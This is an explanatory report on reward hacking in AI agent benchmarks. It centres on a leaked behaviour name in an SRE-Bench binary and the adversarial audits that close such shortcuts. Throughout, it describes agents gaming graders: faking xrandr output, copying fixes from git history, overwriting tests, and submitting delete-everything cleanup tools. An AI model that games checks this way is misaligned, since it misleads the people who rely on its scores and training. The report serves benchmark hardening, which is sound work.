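# Reward hacking in agentic benchmarks: leaked names in binaries, other shortcuts, and the adversarial audits that close them

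## How an agent can score without doing the task

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI agent can do. An agent here is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as a command line. It reads files, runs programs, looks at the output and tries something else. Developers use the scores to compare models, and use similar tasks to train them. Reward hacking is earning credit for such a task without doing it.

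Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks, has a typical structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment in which the agent works), a test suite that checks whether the task is complete, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The test suite is the grader, which many researchers call the verifier. The agent should not have access to the reference solution, which shows that the task can be solved and lets the maintainers confirm that the grader accepts correct work.

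Most graders check only the result, not how the agent reached it. SWE-bench, which takes its problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, gives the agent the report and the code as it stood before the fix. After the agent submits a change, the grader runs tests that failed before and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent gets credit if every test passes.

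Outcome checks use few resources, are repeatable, and don't penalise an agent for an odd but valid method. But Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that a programmed grader misses any shortcut its writers didn't anticipate. They add that language models used as graders can assess a wider range of behaviour, but are inconsistent and tend to give unearned credit.

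*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual display on a server so that browser tests can take screenshots at three resolutions. The grader checks the result using `xrandr`, a standard command that lists the resolutions a display offers. Agents passed by replacing `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three expected lines. They also passed by building empty software packages with the same names as the required drivers, which the package manager listed as installed. The server had no working display in either case.

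Zhong and colleagues call a grader hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction, and they call one successful instance an exploit. In this report, a shortcut is the feature of the task or grader that makes an exploit possible. A grader can be hackable before any agent has hacked it. Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks, without showing them the grader's code, and found 323 tasks (16%) hackable. This figure doesn't measure how often agents use shortcuts when they are simply asked to do the work.

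### From a cleaning robot to 30.4% of runs

The term "reward hacking" is older than language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where a clever, easy solution maximises the objective on paper but perverts what the designer wanted. In its example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision, or cover a mess with something it can't see through.

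In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench ("RE" stands for "research engineering"). On HCAST, another METR task suite, the figure for the same model was 0.7%. Luo and colleagues, who cite both figures, say the gap may be partly due to agents being able to see the scoring function on RE-Bench. The more than fortyfold difference suggests that how often o3 reward-hacks depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

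More recently, Luo and colleagues examined passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and counted a task against a model if any of its passing attempts showed evidence of deliberate exploitation. On 49 matched tasks, the rate rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later model Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models also rose, from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

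Luo and colleagues decline to conclude that the newest models have learned not to cheat, and they seem right. Most of the fall came from one kind of exploit, copying the fix out of the project's git history (the stored record of every past change to the code), and the runs differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this had only a small effect for the Anthropic pair, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. A change in the set-up could account for some of the rest, and a low rate for one model is poor evidence that the shortcut is gone.

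False scores misrank models on leaderboards. When a benchmark measures a dangerous skill, they can also mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* raises this concern about evaluations that inform the company's deployment decisions. The harm is more direct in training, because the reward reinforces the shortcut.

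### Contamination, cheating and bad tests

Three other faults also make a benchmark score wrong, and people often run them together with reward hacking. They need different repairs.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes a task, its solution or its source code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that human engineers vetted. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google on this subset, and all three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

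A contaminated agent already knows the answer, or part of it, from training, so it can score without accessing anything off limits during the run. Patching the grader won't help, and the usual remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. An agent that instead finds the same answer during the test, for example by digging a bug fix out of the git history, is reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fixes.

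Sometimes the developer of the tested agent supplies the answers. Zhong and colleagues call this developer-assisted cheating and set it aside, arguing that a developer who controls the software around the model can get past any defence written into the grader. The Terminal-Bench team described several cases in a notice about the integrity of its leaderboard. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file, and later apologised. Another had uploaded each task's test folder along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. The team gives a reward-hacked attempt a score of zero, but removes the whole submission if the developer cheated.

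The line between cheating and reward hacking is not always clear. A third agent on the same list began its runs by writing itself a notes file, and in several instances it downloaded the solution from the internet into that file. The Terminal-Bench team listed this under cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking. Under a workable rule from Wang and colleagues, an exploit counts as reward hacking only if it relies on information a model can observe and actions it can take during a normal evaluation. If someone tampered with the set-up beforehand, it is cheating.

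Some tests reject correct work, which lowers scores, whereas reward hacking raises them. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not consistently solved, and they found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. That percentage doesn't carry over to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose these 138 for their difficulty. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails.

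Tests can also be so lax that an incomplete fix passes. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers chose thin test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of tasks. Such a grader is hackable by the definition above, but an agent that submits an incomplete fix in good faith has hardly hacked anything. Luo and colleagues call any pass that doesn't reflect the intended capability an "unearned pass", and use "reward hacking" only where the record shows that the agent deliberately sought the credit.

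These faults can make each other worse. One SWE-bench Verified task has tests that demand a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly require. An honest agent that didn't already know about the parameter would probably fail, so the overly strict tests end up measuring memory. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows it recalling that the parameter was added to Django, the software being fixed, around version 4.1.

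### What a compiled program still contains

Reverse-engineering benchmarks are open to a shortcut that depends on what happens to a program's source code when a developer compiles it. This shortcut involves neither git nor tampering.

People write programs as source code, which is text with readable names for things like functions and variables. A compiler translates this into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and saves it in a file called a binary. The processor doesn't need most of the names. Functions become addresses, variables become places in memory, and comments vanish. But some readable text, such as messages, menu entries and file names, usually remains because the program needs it while it runs. Many binaries also contain a symbol table, which lists the names and addresses of functions and variables for use by linkers and debuggers. Stripping a binary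 deletes most of that table, which makes the program much harder to read but doesn't change how it runs.

Reverse engineering means working out what a binary does without its source code. Analysts convert the bytes back into readable instructions, reconstruct something like source code where they can, and watch the program run. The skill matters because so much important software is available only as binaries. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited come from vendors who don't release source code.

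String scanning is much humbler. It means listing every run of readable characters in the file and searching the list, which takes one command and no understanding of the code. Consider a made-up game with a secret event, and a task that asks the agent to find the event and set it off:

```c
void end_turn(int floor, int torches, int turns) {
    if (floor == 7 && torches == 0 && turns % 13 == 0)
        start_event("hidden_lantern_feast");
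}
```

The benchmark's designer wants the agent to study the machine code, work out how the game handles turns, and discover that something unusual happens on the seventh floor when the player has no torches and the turn number is a multiple of 13. Compiling and stripping remove the names `end_turn`, `floor`, `torches` and `turns`, and the three conditions become a handful of instructions among many thousands. But the text in quotation marks stays in the file unchanged, because the game passes it to `start_event` when it runs.

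The agent lists the program's readable text, searches for "hidden", and finds the name in seconds. It then uses an ordinary analysis tool to find the instruction that refers to that name. The conditions are right next to that instruction. The agent still has to read three comparisons, but it has skipped the hard part, which was searching the rest of the program. If the task had asked only for the event's name, the first command would have been enough to solve it.

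Spence and colleagues found a leak of this kind in an early build of their own benchmark, SRE-Bench. They also found that stripping the symbols lowered agents' scores a lot. Compiler optimisation (rewriting code so that it runs faster) and static linking (copying library code into the binary) barely affected the scores, although both are classic obstacles for human analysts. Spence and colleagues infer that current agents rely more on names than on reasoning about the instructions, which may explain why a stray name helps an agent so much.

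Whether the agent in the made-up game reward-hacked depends on the definition. It found the event and triggered it, which satisfies at least the letter of the instruction, so its behavior doesn't clearly count as reward hacking under the test of Zhong and colleagues. It does count under the Terminal-Bench team's definition, because the agent resolved the task through a loophole, without demonstrating the capability the task was meant to measure. That definition seems better for a benchmark of reverse engineering, though it is harder to apply, since human analysts also list a program's text.

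## A readable name in a binary: the SRE-Bench case

SRE-Bench tests whether agents can reverse-engineer realistic programs they have never seen. Spence and colleagues published their paper on it in August 2026 and have since revised it. The revision adds results from newer models, which make the benchmark look much easier than it did in August, and names the models the team used to look for shortcuts.

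The benchmark contains 19 programs averaging about 16,900 lines of code. Specialists wrote them from scratch in C, C++, Rust and Go, following designs that the team will never release, so the source code should not be in any model's training data. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on the programs, their graders and the software that protects them.

The team made 16 builds of each of the 16 programs that run on Linux, for a total of 256 binaries. Eight of each program's builds are ordinary, one for every combination of three choices: with or without compiler optimisation, with or without symbols, and with libraries copied in or loaded separately. The other eight are protected by a set of 44 techniques that hinder analysis without changing what the program does, such as encrypting the code and decrypting each part only when the program needs it. The remaining three programs are firmware,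 the built-in software of a device, and have two builds each, which brings the total to 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, making 1,572 tasks in all.

The 114 tasks contain far fewer distinct problems. They come from 19 programs with six tasks each, and the four games behave identically although each is written in a different language. A single leaked name could therefore spoil many tasks at once.

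| Domain | Programs | What the agent must do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | Work out a private, encrypted protocol and write a client that uses it | A live server scores how far the client gets |
| Game | 4 | Find and set off six hidden behaviours | A program replays the agent's moves and reports which behaviours occurred |
| File format | 4 | Write a decoder for an unknown archive format | A program compares the recovered files with the originals, byte for byte |
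| Malware | 4 | Write a tool that cleans up after a harmless imitation of malware | A program infects a test environment, runs the tool and inspects the result |
| Firmware | 3 | Take control of a fictional locked chip | A software imitation of the chip records which of six milestones the agent reaches |

All grading is deterministic, with fixed rules deciding the score. Each program also has a private reference solution that earns full marks, and the team reruns it during development to check that a change hasn't broken the legitimate way to solve the task.

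During a scored run, the agent works in an isolated container with the binary, some supporting material and professional analysis tools. The designers remove the grader's code, the reference solution and any leftovers from development, and the agent gets no feedback on its score. These precautions block several of the easier ways to cheat, but they don't cover the binary, which the designers have to give the agent.

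### How the name gave away the trigger

Spence and colleagues report that an early build of the binary still contained, as readable text, the internal name of a hidden behaviour that one of the tasks targeted. An agent scanned the file's text and used the name to locate the trigger, "without doing any actual RE" (reverse engineering). The team then removed the text and added a regression check that stops the build if a similar leak appears.

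The SRE-Bench paper doesn't identify the program, but it was probably one of the games. The paper uses the terms "hidden behaviour" and "trigger" for the game tasks, and it describes an automatic search that stops a game's build if it finds a forbidden name. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the team also searches the file-format programs for forbidden content when building them.

The game is a dungeon crawler with 20 floors, combat, spells, shops, quests and achievements. The agent gets a player's manual that explains the normal rules but omits six behaviours that never occur in normal play. When one of these behaviours occurs, the game gives no message or sound. The agent therefore can't find them by playing and watching for something odd, and has to find the responsible code among roughly two dozen interacting parts of the program.

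A readable name removes most of that search, as it did in the made-up game with the lantern feast. It is unclear why the real name was in the file, but one plausible reason is bookkeeping. The program that replays the agent's moves has to report which behaviours occurred, and the simplest way to do this is to give each one a readable label.

How much work remains depends on the behaviour. The easiest of the six involves a fixed number and a counter, so an agent that has found the right place in the code has nearly finished. Others require it to reverse a custom hash (a function that scrambles its input into a number) or to combine information from several parts of the game, and the agent would still have to do that work even with a name to guide it. The claim that the agent did no actual reverse engineering is therefore easier to believe for a simple behaviour than for a difficult one, and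 Spence and colleagues don't say which kind it was.

To score, the agent also had to submit a list of moves for the grader to replay, because the grader doesn't accept a name as an answer. This rule is sensible, but the name was still a useful clue.

If the name had survived in all four games in the finished benchmark, it would have affected one task in each of 64 binaries, or about 4% of all tasks, and probably fewer because the protected builds encrypt the program. The effect on the number of fully solved binaries could have been larger. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never completed all six tasks on a game binary, but it completed five on seven of them. If the leaked name had supplied the missing task each time, the model would have fully solved seven game binaries instead of none.

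Removing the text fixed the known leak, and the regression check should catch the same name if it comes back. However, Spence and colleagues write that the check searches the stripped binary, and half of the ordinary builds aren't stripped. Vals AI's list includes binaries such as `revgame__c-opt-sym-static`, where `sym` indicates that the symbols are still there. If a programmer had named a function after a hidden behaviour, the name would be visible in this build even though a search of the stripped version found nothing. The paper doesn't say whether the team renamed such functions or searched these builds too.

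GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on games with symbols, averaging 4.25 of six tasks across the ordinary builds on Vals AI's list, compared with 3.69 on games without them. Harmless function names also help an agent navigate a binary, so this gap isn't evidence of a remaining leak. If all six internal names had been visible, one might have expected at least one full solution.

Readable text also helped an agent in another of the team's experiments. The team made the protection software display notices asking AI agents to decline the job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 recognised the notices as inert in a single step of reasoning, and in one configuration the notice helped an agent find the protected code by marking its location. The team has switched the notices off by default and reports the idea as a failure.

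### A cleanup tool that deletes everything

The audits also found a shortcut in the malware tasks that had nothing to do with names. The program in these tasks imitates six kinds of malicious behaviour. For example, one part scrambles files as ransomware does, and another pretends to mine cryptocurrency. The program is harmless and stays within a test environment. The agent must study the binary and write a tool that undoes the damage.

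An honest solution has to work out which files, settings and running processes belong to each of the malware's behaviours. A tool that deletes everything is much easier to write, and it passes if the grader only checks that the malicious material is gone. On a real computer, it would also destroy the owner's data.

Spence and colleagues closed this shortcut by requiring the agent's tool to leave harmless data intact. Before the infection, the grader plants ordinary files and records the state of the environment. Some of these files closely resemble the malicious ones, so a tool that deletes whatever looks suspicious will fail too. The grader then runs the malware, records what needs to be removed or repaired, runs the agent's tool and compares the result with both records.

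The second record is evidence that the file had existed. Without it, the grader could give the tool credit for removing a file that was missing only because the malware never created it.

The agent earns a point for each behaviour, but only if its tool removes the malicious material, preserves the harmless data and prevents the behaviour from returning. If the tool changes anything it should have left alone, the agent loses all six points. The names, locations and keys the malware uses change on every run, so the agent can't write a tool that just deletes the items it saw in one infection.

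This grader seems much better than one that only looks for malicious files, but it is also very strict. Malware was the lowest-scoring domain for most models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 out of six points there, compared with at least 1.67 in every other domain. Spence and colleagues suggest the strict grading may partly explain the low scores.

A later comparison supports them, at least for one model. They added one sentence to the instructions explaining how the grader judges a cleanup. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 then completed all six tasks in 82.1% of attempts across the whole benchmark, up from 76.3%. Only 64 of the 262 binaries are malware, so if the sentence affected only those, the rate on malware must have risen by about 24 percentage points. For Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, the overall rate rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

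So Opus 5.5 probably failed some tasks because it misunderstood what counted as a clean computer, but the benchmark scored these as failures to reverse-engineer the malware. The team reports both sets of results and uses those from the clearer instructions in its main table of Anthropic models.

### Defences in the five domains

Spence and colleagues credit the audits with finding only those two shortcuts. It isn't clear which of the benchmark's many other defences came from audit findings and which were part of the original design.

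In the network tasks, the agent gets a working client program and five partial recordings of its traffic, and has to write its own client for a live server. Recording a successful session and sending the same messages again fails because the server creates a new key for every session, which makes the old messages invalid. The server also accepts no more than 64 messages per connection, so the agent can't just try thousands of guesses.

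The server never reveals the score or the milestones. An agent that could see its score could change one thing at a time and keep whatever helped, without understanding why. The designers also masked the expected answers in the binary so that a scan wouldn't find them, and included working features, such as compression, that don't affect the score. An agent that studies whichever parts look important may spend a long time on these decoys.

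The games also contain decoys. Some ordinary parts of the code use custom hashes and unusual numbers like those the hidden behaviours depend on, and in a few cases exactly the same number, so searching for odd-looking code produces false leads. The games store their text and many of their important numbers encoded, and decode them as they run. This goes further than the search for forbidden names, which can only catch names that somebody thought to list.

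The file-format tasks have a different weakness, because compression software normally contains code for both packing and unpacking files. If the binary included the unpacking code, an agent could run or copy it without learning how the format works. The team therefore supplies only the packing code. Automatic checks inspect the program's symbols and dependencies during the build to confirm that it contains no unpacking code, and another check forbids standard compression libraries, which a model might recognise. The team also withholds the original files so that the agent cannot copy them.

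In the firmware tasks, the agent connects to an emulated chip and can send up to 5,000 commands per session. Each session has a new secret. The scoring code is in the emulator, not the firmware, so the agent can't find it by studying the firmware. The agent is told to take control of the device but isn't given the six milestones, so it has to discover them itself. These tasks also have decoys, including well-known checksum algorithms in irrelevant parts of the firmware.

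These defences aren't equally strong. Keeping the scoring code on another machine works however clever the agent is, provided that the machine is secure. New secrets also defeat simple replay by any agent. Decoys and limits on messages only make a shortcut take more effort, and a capable agent may still find one. Spence and colleagues don't measure what each defence contributes, for example by removing the decoys and seeing whether scores rise, so each defence can be judged only by reasoning about how it works.

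Hiding the milestones also makes the task harder for agents that don't cheat. A real analyst examining a device would usually know what the client wanted to find out. Hiding them may still be reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can work out the structure of an unfamiliar system. But a low score could then mean that the agent understood the code and pursued the wrong goal.

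### What the scores cover

In the August version of the paper, Spence and colleagues tested five models and described reverse engineering as largely unsolved. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 61.4% of the available points and completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the 254 binaries for which it produced a result that the team could grade. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, a project page from a Columbia University lab, gives the same results but wrongly describes the 31.5% as a share of programs.

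The revised version adds GPT-6 Astra, which completed all six tasks on 82.3% of the binaries with a gradable result. Only 181 binaries had one, largely because the model often refused the work on safety grounds. Vals AI counts every run without a gradable result as a failure, and by that method Astra's score drops to about 57% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to just under 31%.

None of Astra's 181 graded runs involved a game or firmware, so its headline score excludes the domain where the leaked name was probably found. The team tested Astra on games in a separate evaluation, with the safeguards off and no spending limit. In that evaluation, Astra completed all six tasks in about 68% of its attempts at games and 88.0% of its attempts overall. It fully solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once in four attempts.

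### What the team doesn't report about its audits

Spence and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra for the audits. The agents attacked unfinished tasks under the real grader, and whenever one found a way to earn credit without reverse engineering, the team patched it and continued. They report little else about the procedure and don't give the number of audits, the number of shortcuts found, how often agents used them, or the scores before and after the fixes.

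The most serious omission is the scores. A leaked name might have raised an agent's score a lot, or it might have only saved the agent some time on a task it would have solved anyway. Finding out would require running the same agent on the same program with and without the name. The estimate of 4% of tasks puts an upper bound only on the damage from a single name, and nobody outside the team knows how many other shortcuts there were.

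The team withholds trigger conditions and solutions because the paper may end up in the training data of future models. It also tested its task descriptions by masking the details and checking that a small model could recover them from the binaries within 200 requests. But secrecy can't explain why the paper gives no counts, since the number of audits wouldn't help anyone trigger a hidden behaviour.

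It would also help to know what instructions the auditing agents had and whether they could read the grader's code. If the agent that found the name was just trying to complete the task, other agents would probably do the same in a scored run. If the team had told it to look for shortcuts, the finding shows that the leak was usable but gives little idea of how often agents would have used it. Access to the grader's code matters because an agent with it can find weaknesses that a tested agent might never notice.

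The revised paper also doesn't specify when Astra joined the audits. Astra wasn't among the models tested in August, so the August scores may come from binaries that Opus 4.8 had attacked but Astra hadn't. That could matter because Astra is far better at these tasks than the other models in the public comparison and may find shortcuts the others miss.

The paper also doesn't report checking the scored runs for shortcuts, which Luo and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro. The audits took place during development, and any shortcut they missed would still be in the finished binaries. Astra can now solve almost every binary at least once, so its successful runs would be a good place to look for missed shortcuts.

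## Deciding which shortcuts invalidate a score

Anyone who searches an agent's successful runs for shortcuts has to decide what counts as one. An agent that overwrites the test files clearly hasn't done the work. The leaked name in SRE-Bench is a harder case, because the agent only listed the text in a file the benchmark had given it, and many human analysts would have started the same way.

### Human analysts also start with the text

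In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers, asking each to choose a program they had recently analysed and repeat the work while sharing their screen. Fifteen began by listing the program's readable text and its API calls (requests to the operating system or a library, for example to open a file). When they later examined particular parts of the code, 11 used variable names as clues. Votipka and colleagues warn that this kind of study can't establish how common or effective a method is, but 15 out of 16 is still evidence that many reverse engineers start this way.

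One participant worked much as the SRE-Bench agent did. He started an application, saw a pop-up about the limited features of the free version, and searched the code for the pop-up's text because he expected the licence check to be nearby. Nobody would accuse him of cheating, so if an auditor calls the same move by an agent a shortcut, one could object that the benchmark no longer measures reverse engineering as people practise it.

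A second study gives this objection less support. *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) recorded 72 people, including 33 classed as experts, as they analysed two small programs. The participants had to find the input that makes each program print "Success!!", so they all knew what text to look for. Yet only six of the experts searched for it and worked backward from it on the first program, and eight did so on the second. The others worked forward from the start. The study found no significant difference in solving time between the approaches.

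These programs had only 146 and 207 lines of code, so there wasn't much to search. Working backward from a revealing piece of text would save far more time in a program of 17,000 lines. Mantovani and colleagues also stripped the binaries, so their results don't show how analysts use function names.

The objection is right that string scanning is a normal part of the skill, but not everything an agent finds that way is a fair clue. The pop-up message was in the application because its users had to read it, and it gave the analyst a rough idea of where to look. The name in SRE-Bench was the benchmark author's label for what the agent had to find. It identified that piece of code as a target, which ordinary program text wouldn't do.

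### Three questions to ask about a clue

An auditor can ask whether a real target would contain the clue, whether the instructions permit agents to use it, and whether it lets them bypass the ability the benchmark is said to measure. Each question is useful, but none gives the right answer every time.

Because a benchmark is a substitute for real work, it seems natural to ask whether a shortcut would also exist in real targets. The trouble with this test is that it makes the SRE-Bench leak fair, since real programs, including malware, leak names too. One participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues showed code from a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control. Its readable text included the addresses of well-known websites, and from these and the API calls he worked out that the malware was checking for an internet connection. A game developer who hides a secret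 event also has to name it, and may well leave the name in the finished file.

Asking the same question can also lead us to reject acceptable clues, such as a benchmark's instructions. These usually tell the agent what kind of program it has and what to look for, and nobody calls them a shortcut. Yet most real targets come with no such help. Only two of the 16 analysts had even a short description of their program when they began.

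Checking whether the instructions permit a shortcut doesn't settle whether it invalidates the score either. SRE-Bench's standard tools include a command for listing a file's text, so the agent that found the name was using them as intended. An agent can also follow every rule and score without doing anything. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. The agent should recognise the problem and leave the booking alone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline section. An agent built on the language model GPT-4o passed only 35% of that section.

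The instructions matter more for judging the agent's conduct than for judging whether its score is valid. It is worth knowing that an agent used a forbidden method, even if the method took great skill. But an agent can behave well and still get a meaningless score.

The third question, whether the clue bypasses the ability being tested, is the most useful because it is about the score itself. Spence and colleagues write that an agent can trigger a hidden behaviour in their games only by reconstructing the logic responsible for it. The leaked name made that claim at least partly false, so it was a shortcut even though a real game might contain a similar name.

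The weakness here is that whether a shortcut invalidates a score depends on how the authors describe the ability being measured. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tests agents on small programs that encrypt their input with one of 48 standard algorithms. An agent earns a quarter of the points for naming the algorithm, which it can often do by recognising characteristic numbers in the code. SRE-Bench treats this as a shortcut. Its network programs borrow the structure of standard encryption methods but use different numbers, so that an agent can't identify the methods that way.

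Both choices are defensible, but points for recognition can take little work to earn. Chen and colleagues ran a pattern-matching tool on their programs, and it identified 20 of the 48 algorithms without understanding the code. After they disguised the numbers in the hardest version, the tool identified only one. Their human experts also struggled to identify the algorithms in that version. The same points therefore require much more analysis at one difficulty level than at another.

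An auditor should therefore rely mainly on the question about ability, and should have the benchmark's developers write down what they mean to measure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the auditor can too easily excuse a shortcut that raises a favoured model's score, or condemn a clever solution. Asking about real targets still helps, since a clue that analysts use every day probably belongs to the skill unless the developers have excluded it.

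### How much do names help?

Spence and colleagues deliberately kept the symbols in half of their ordinary builds, which let them measure how much agents depend on names. Stripping the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71% and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by 10–15%. GPT-6 Astra's score barely changed, averaging 5.39 and 5.36 out of six in the two conditions.

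Spence and colleagues conclude that weaker models rely more on names to understand a program. This is plausible, but the percentages make the difference look larger than it is in points. The four weakest models average about one point or less out of six across the whole benchmark, so even a 71% loss is small in points. Astra scored close to full marks with or without symbols, so names could add little to its score. Its graded runs also included no games, so it would be wrong to infer that a leaked name couldn't help Astra find a hidden behaviour.

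A model that does worse without function names needs more help than one that doesn't, but reading them isn't cheating, so these results don't make symbols a shortcut. It would be a mistake, though, to use a score from builds with symbols as evidence that an agent can analyse programs without them. Readers can avoid this mistake because Spence and colleagues report the two conditions separately.

A function name that reveals an answer is different. Suppose the made-up game with the lantern feast had kept its symbols, including a function called `check_lantern_feast`. A real game could contain such a name, and the agent would be free to read it, but it would give away as much as the leaked text did. A sensible policy would be to keep ordinary names and rename any function whose name identifies a target.

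Spence and colleagues do not say whether any such names survive in the builds with symbols, and their paper is inconsistent about which builds agents received. According to the appendix, the agent in the network tasks receives only a stripped binary, but the comparison above requires agents to have worked on unstripped ones. This is probably loose wording, but it makes it harder to guess whether the names survive.

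If a name that reveals the answer did survive, it might distort the ranking as well as the scores. Weaker models seem to benefit more from names, so the leak might make them appear closer to the strongest models than they are.

### Recognising the program

An agent may not need a name if it recognises the program. If it realises that a binary is a version of gzip, a common compression program whose source code is public, it can use what it learned in training about how gzip works. It then only has to find out how this version differs.

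Spence and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is especially vulnerable to this kind of contamination. In many other security tasks, they say, the concern is that a model has seen the exact answer, but in reverse engineering even a rough idea of what the program does helps the agent interpret everything else.

They tested the effect with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Two models attempted the same compression task on three programs, each in the same eight unprotected builds. The first was a private compressor of about 1,100 lines, written from scratch. The second was a public version of gzip with about 200 modified lines. The third was RevCompress, a full-scale private program of the kind used in SRE-Bench.

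| Program | Model | Average score (of 6) | Builds fully solved | Cost per build | Time per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Small private compressor | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
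| RevCompress | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.62 | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.5 | 3.75 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

The small compressor and the modified gzip show that neither keeping a program private nor changing a couple of hundred lines of a public one makes it difficult. The two models would have tied on a benchmark built from either kind of program, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many builds of RevCompress as GPT-5.5 did. This is a good practical argument for writing large programs from scratch, despite the effort.

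The argument that recognition made gzip easy is weaker. RevCompress is less familiar than gzip, but it also combines six modified compression methods with a custom error-correction system, so it would probably be harder to analyse even for an agent that had never seen gzip. A cleaner experiment would compare gzip with a private program of similar size and complexity. The sample is also small, since eight builds of one program are close to eight attempts at the same problem.

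Recognizing a known algorithm can be legitimate too. Five of the analysts in the study by Votipka and colleagues searched for public versions of algorithms they thought a program used. One suspected that a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had changed the method.

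This analyst still had to find the encryption code and test his guess. An agent that recognises a whole program can skip much more of the work. That undermines the score on a benchmark of unknown software, such as SRE-Bench. Recognition would be a good skill to test in a benchmark about finding known components in a larger program.

### Was the task at fault, or the grader?

All these cases concern construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. A reading test would have poor construct validity if football fans could answer most of the questions without reading the passage.

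Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to state the ability they want to measure and to make the case for construct validity. Their guidelines, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, divide much of the problem into two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability in question.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader gives credit if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.

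The leaked name in SRE-Bench damaged task validity because the agent could trigger the hidden behaviour with less reverse engineering than the designers intended, although the grader would be right to report that the agent had triggered it. The other shortcut found in SRE-Bench, a cleanup tool that deletes everything, exploits a lack of outcome validity, because a grader that looks only for malicious files gives credit for a task the tool hasn't completed.

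A stricter grader can catch the destructive tool. But the game's grader receives only a list of moves, and an agent that used the leaked name could submit the same moves as one that had studied the code, so the team had to fix the binary rather than the grader.

Some faults fit under either heading. Zhu and colleagues first present the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, then list it among violations of their outcome checks. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the tasks don't require the agent to understand the airline's rules and the grader treats an unchanged booking as enough to pass.

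SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software-engineering work, had a similar problem. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. By replacing the tests with one that always passes, the agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a task problem because the designers hadn't isolated the agent from the answers, although the agent would exploit it by corrupting the grader.

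Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. They also recommend looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results. It reports that a pilot study exposed shortcuts, which the test's designers then closed.

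### One model, three time horizons

After an auditor judges that a run used a shortcut, someone still has to decide how to score it. This choice can change a result greatly, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

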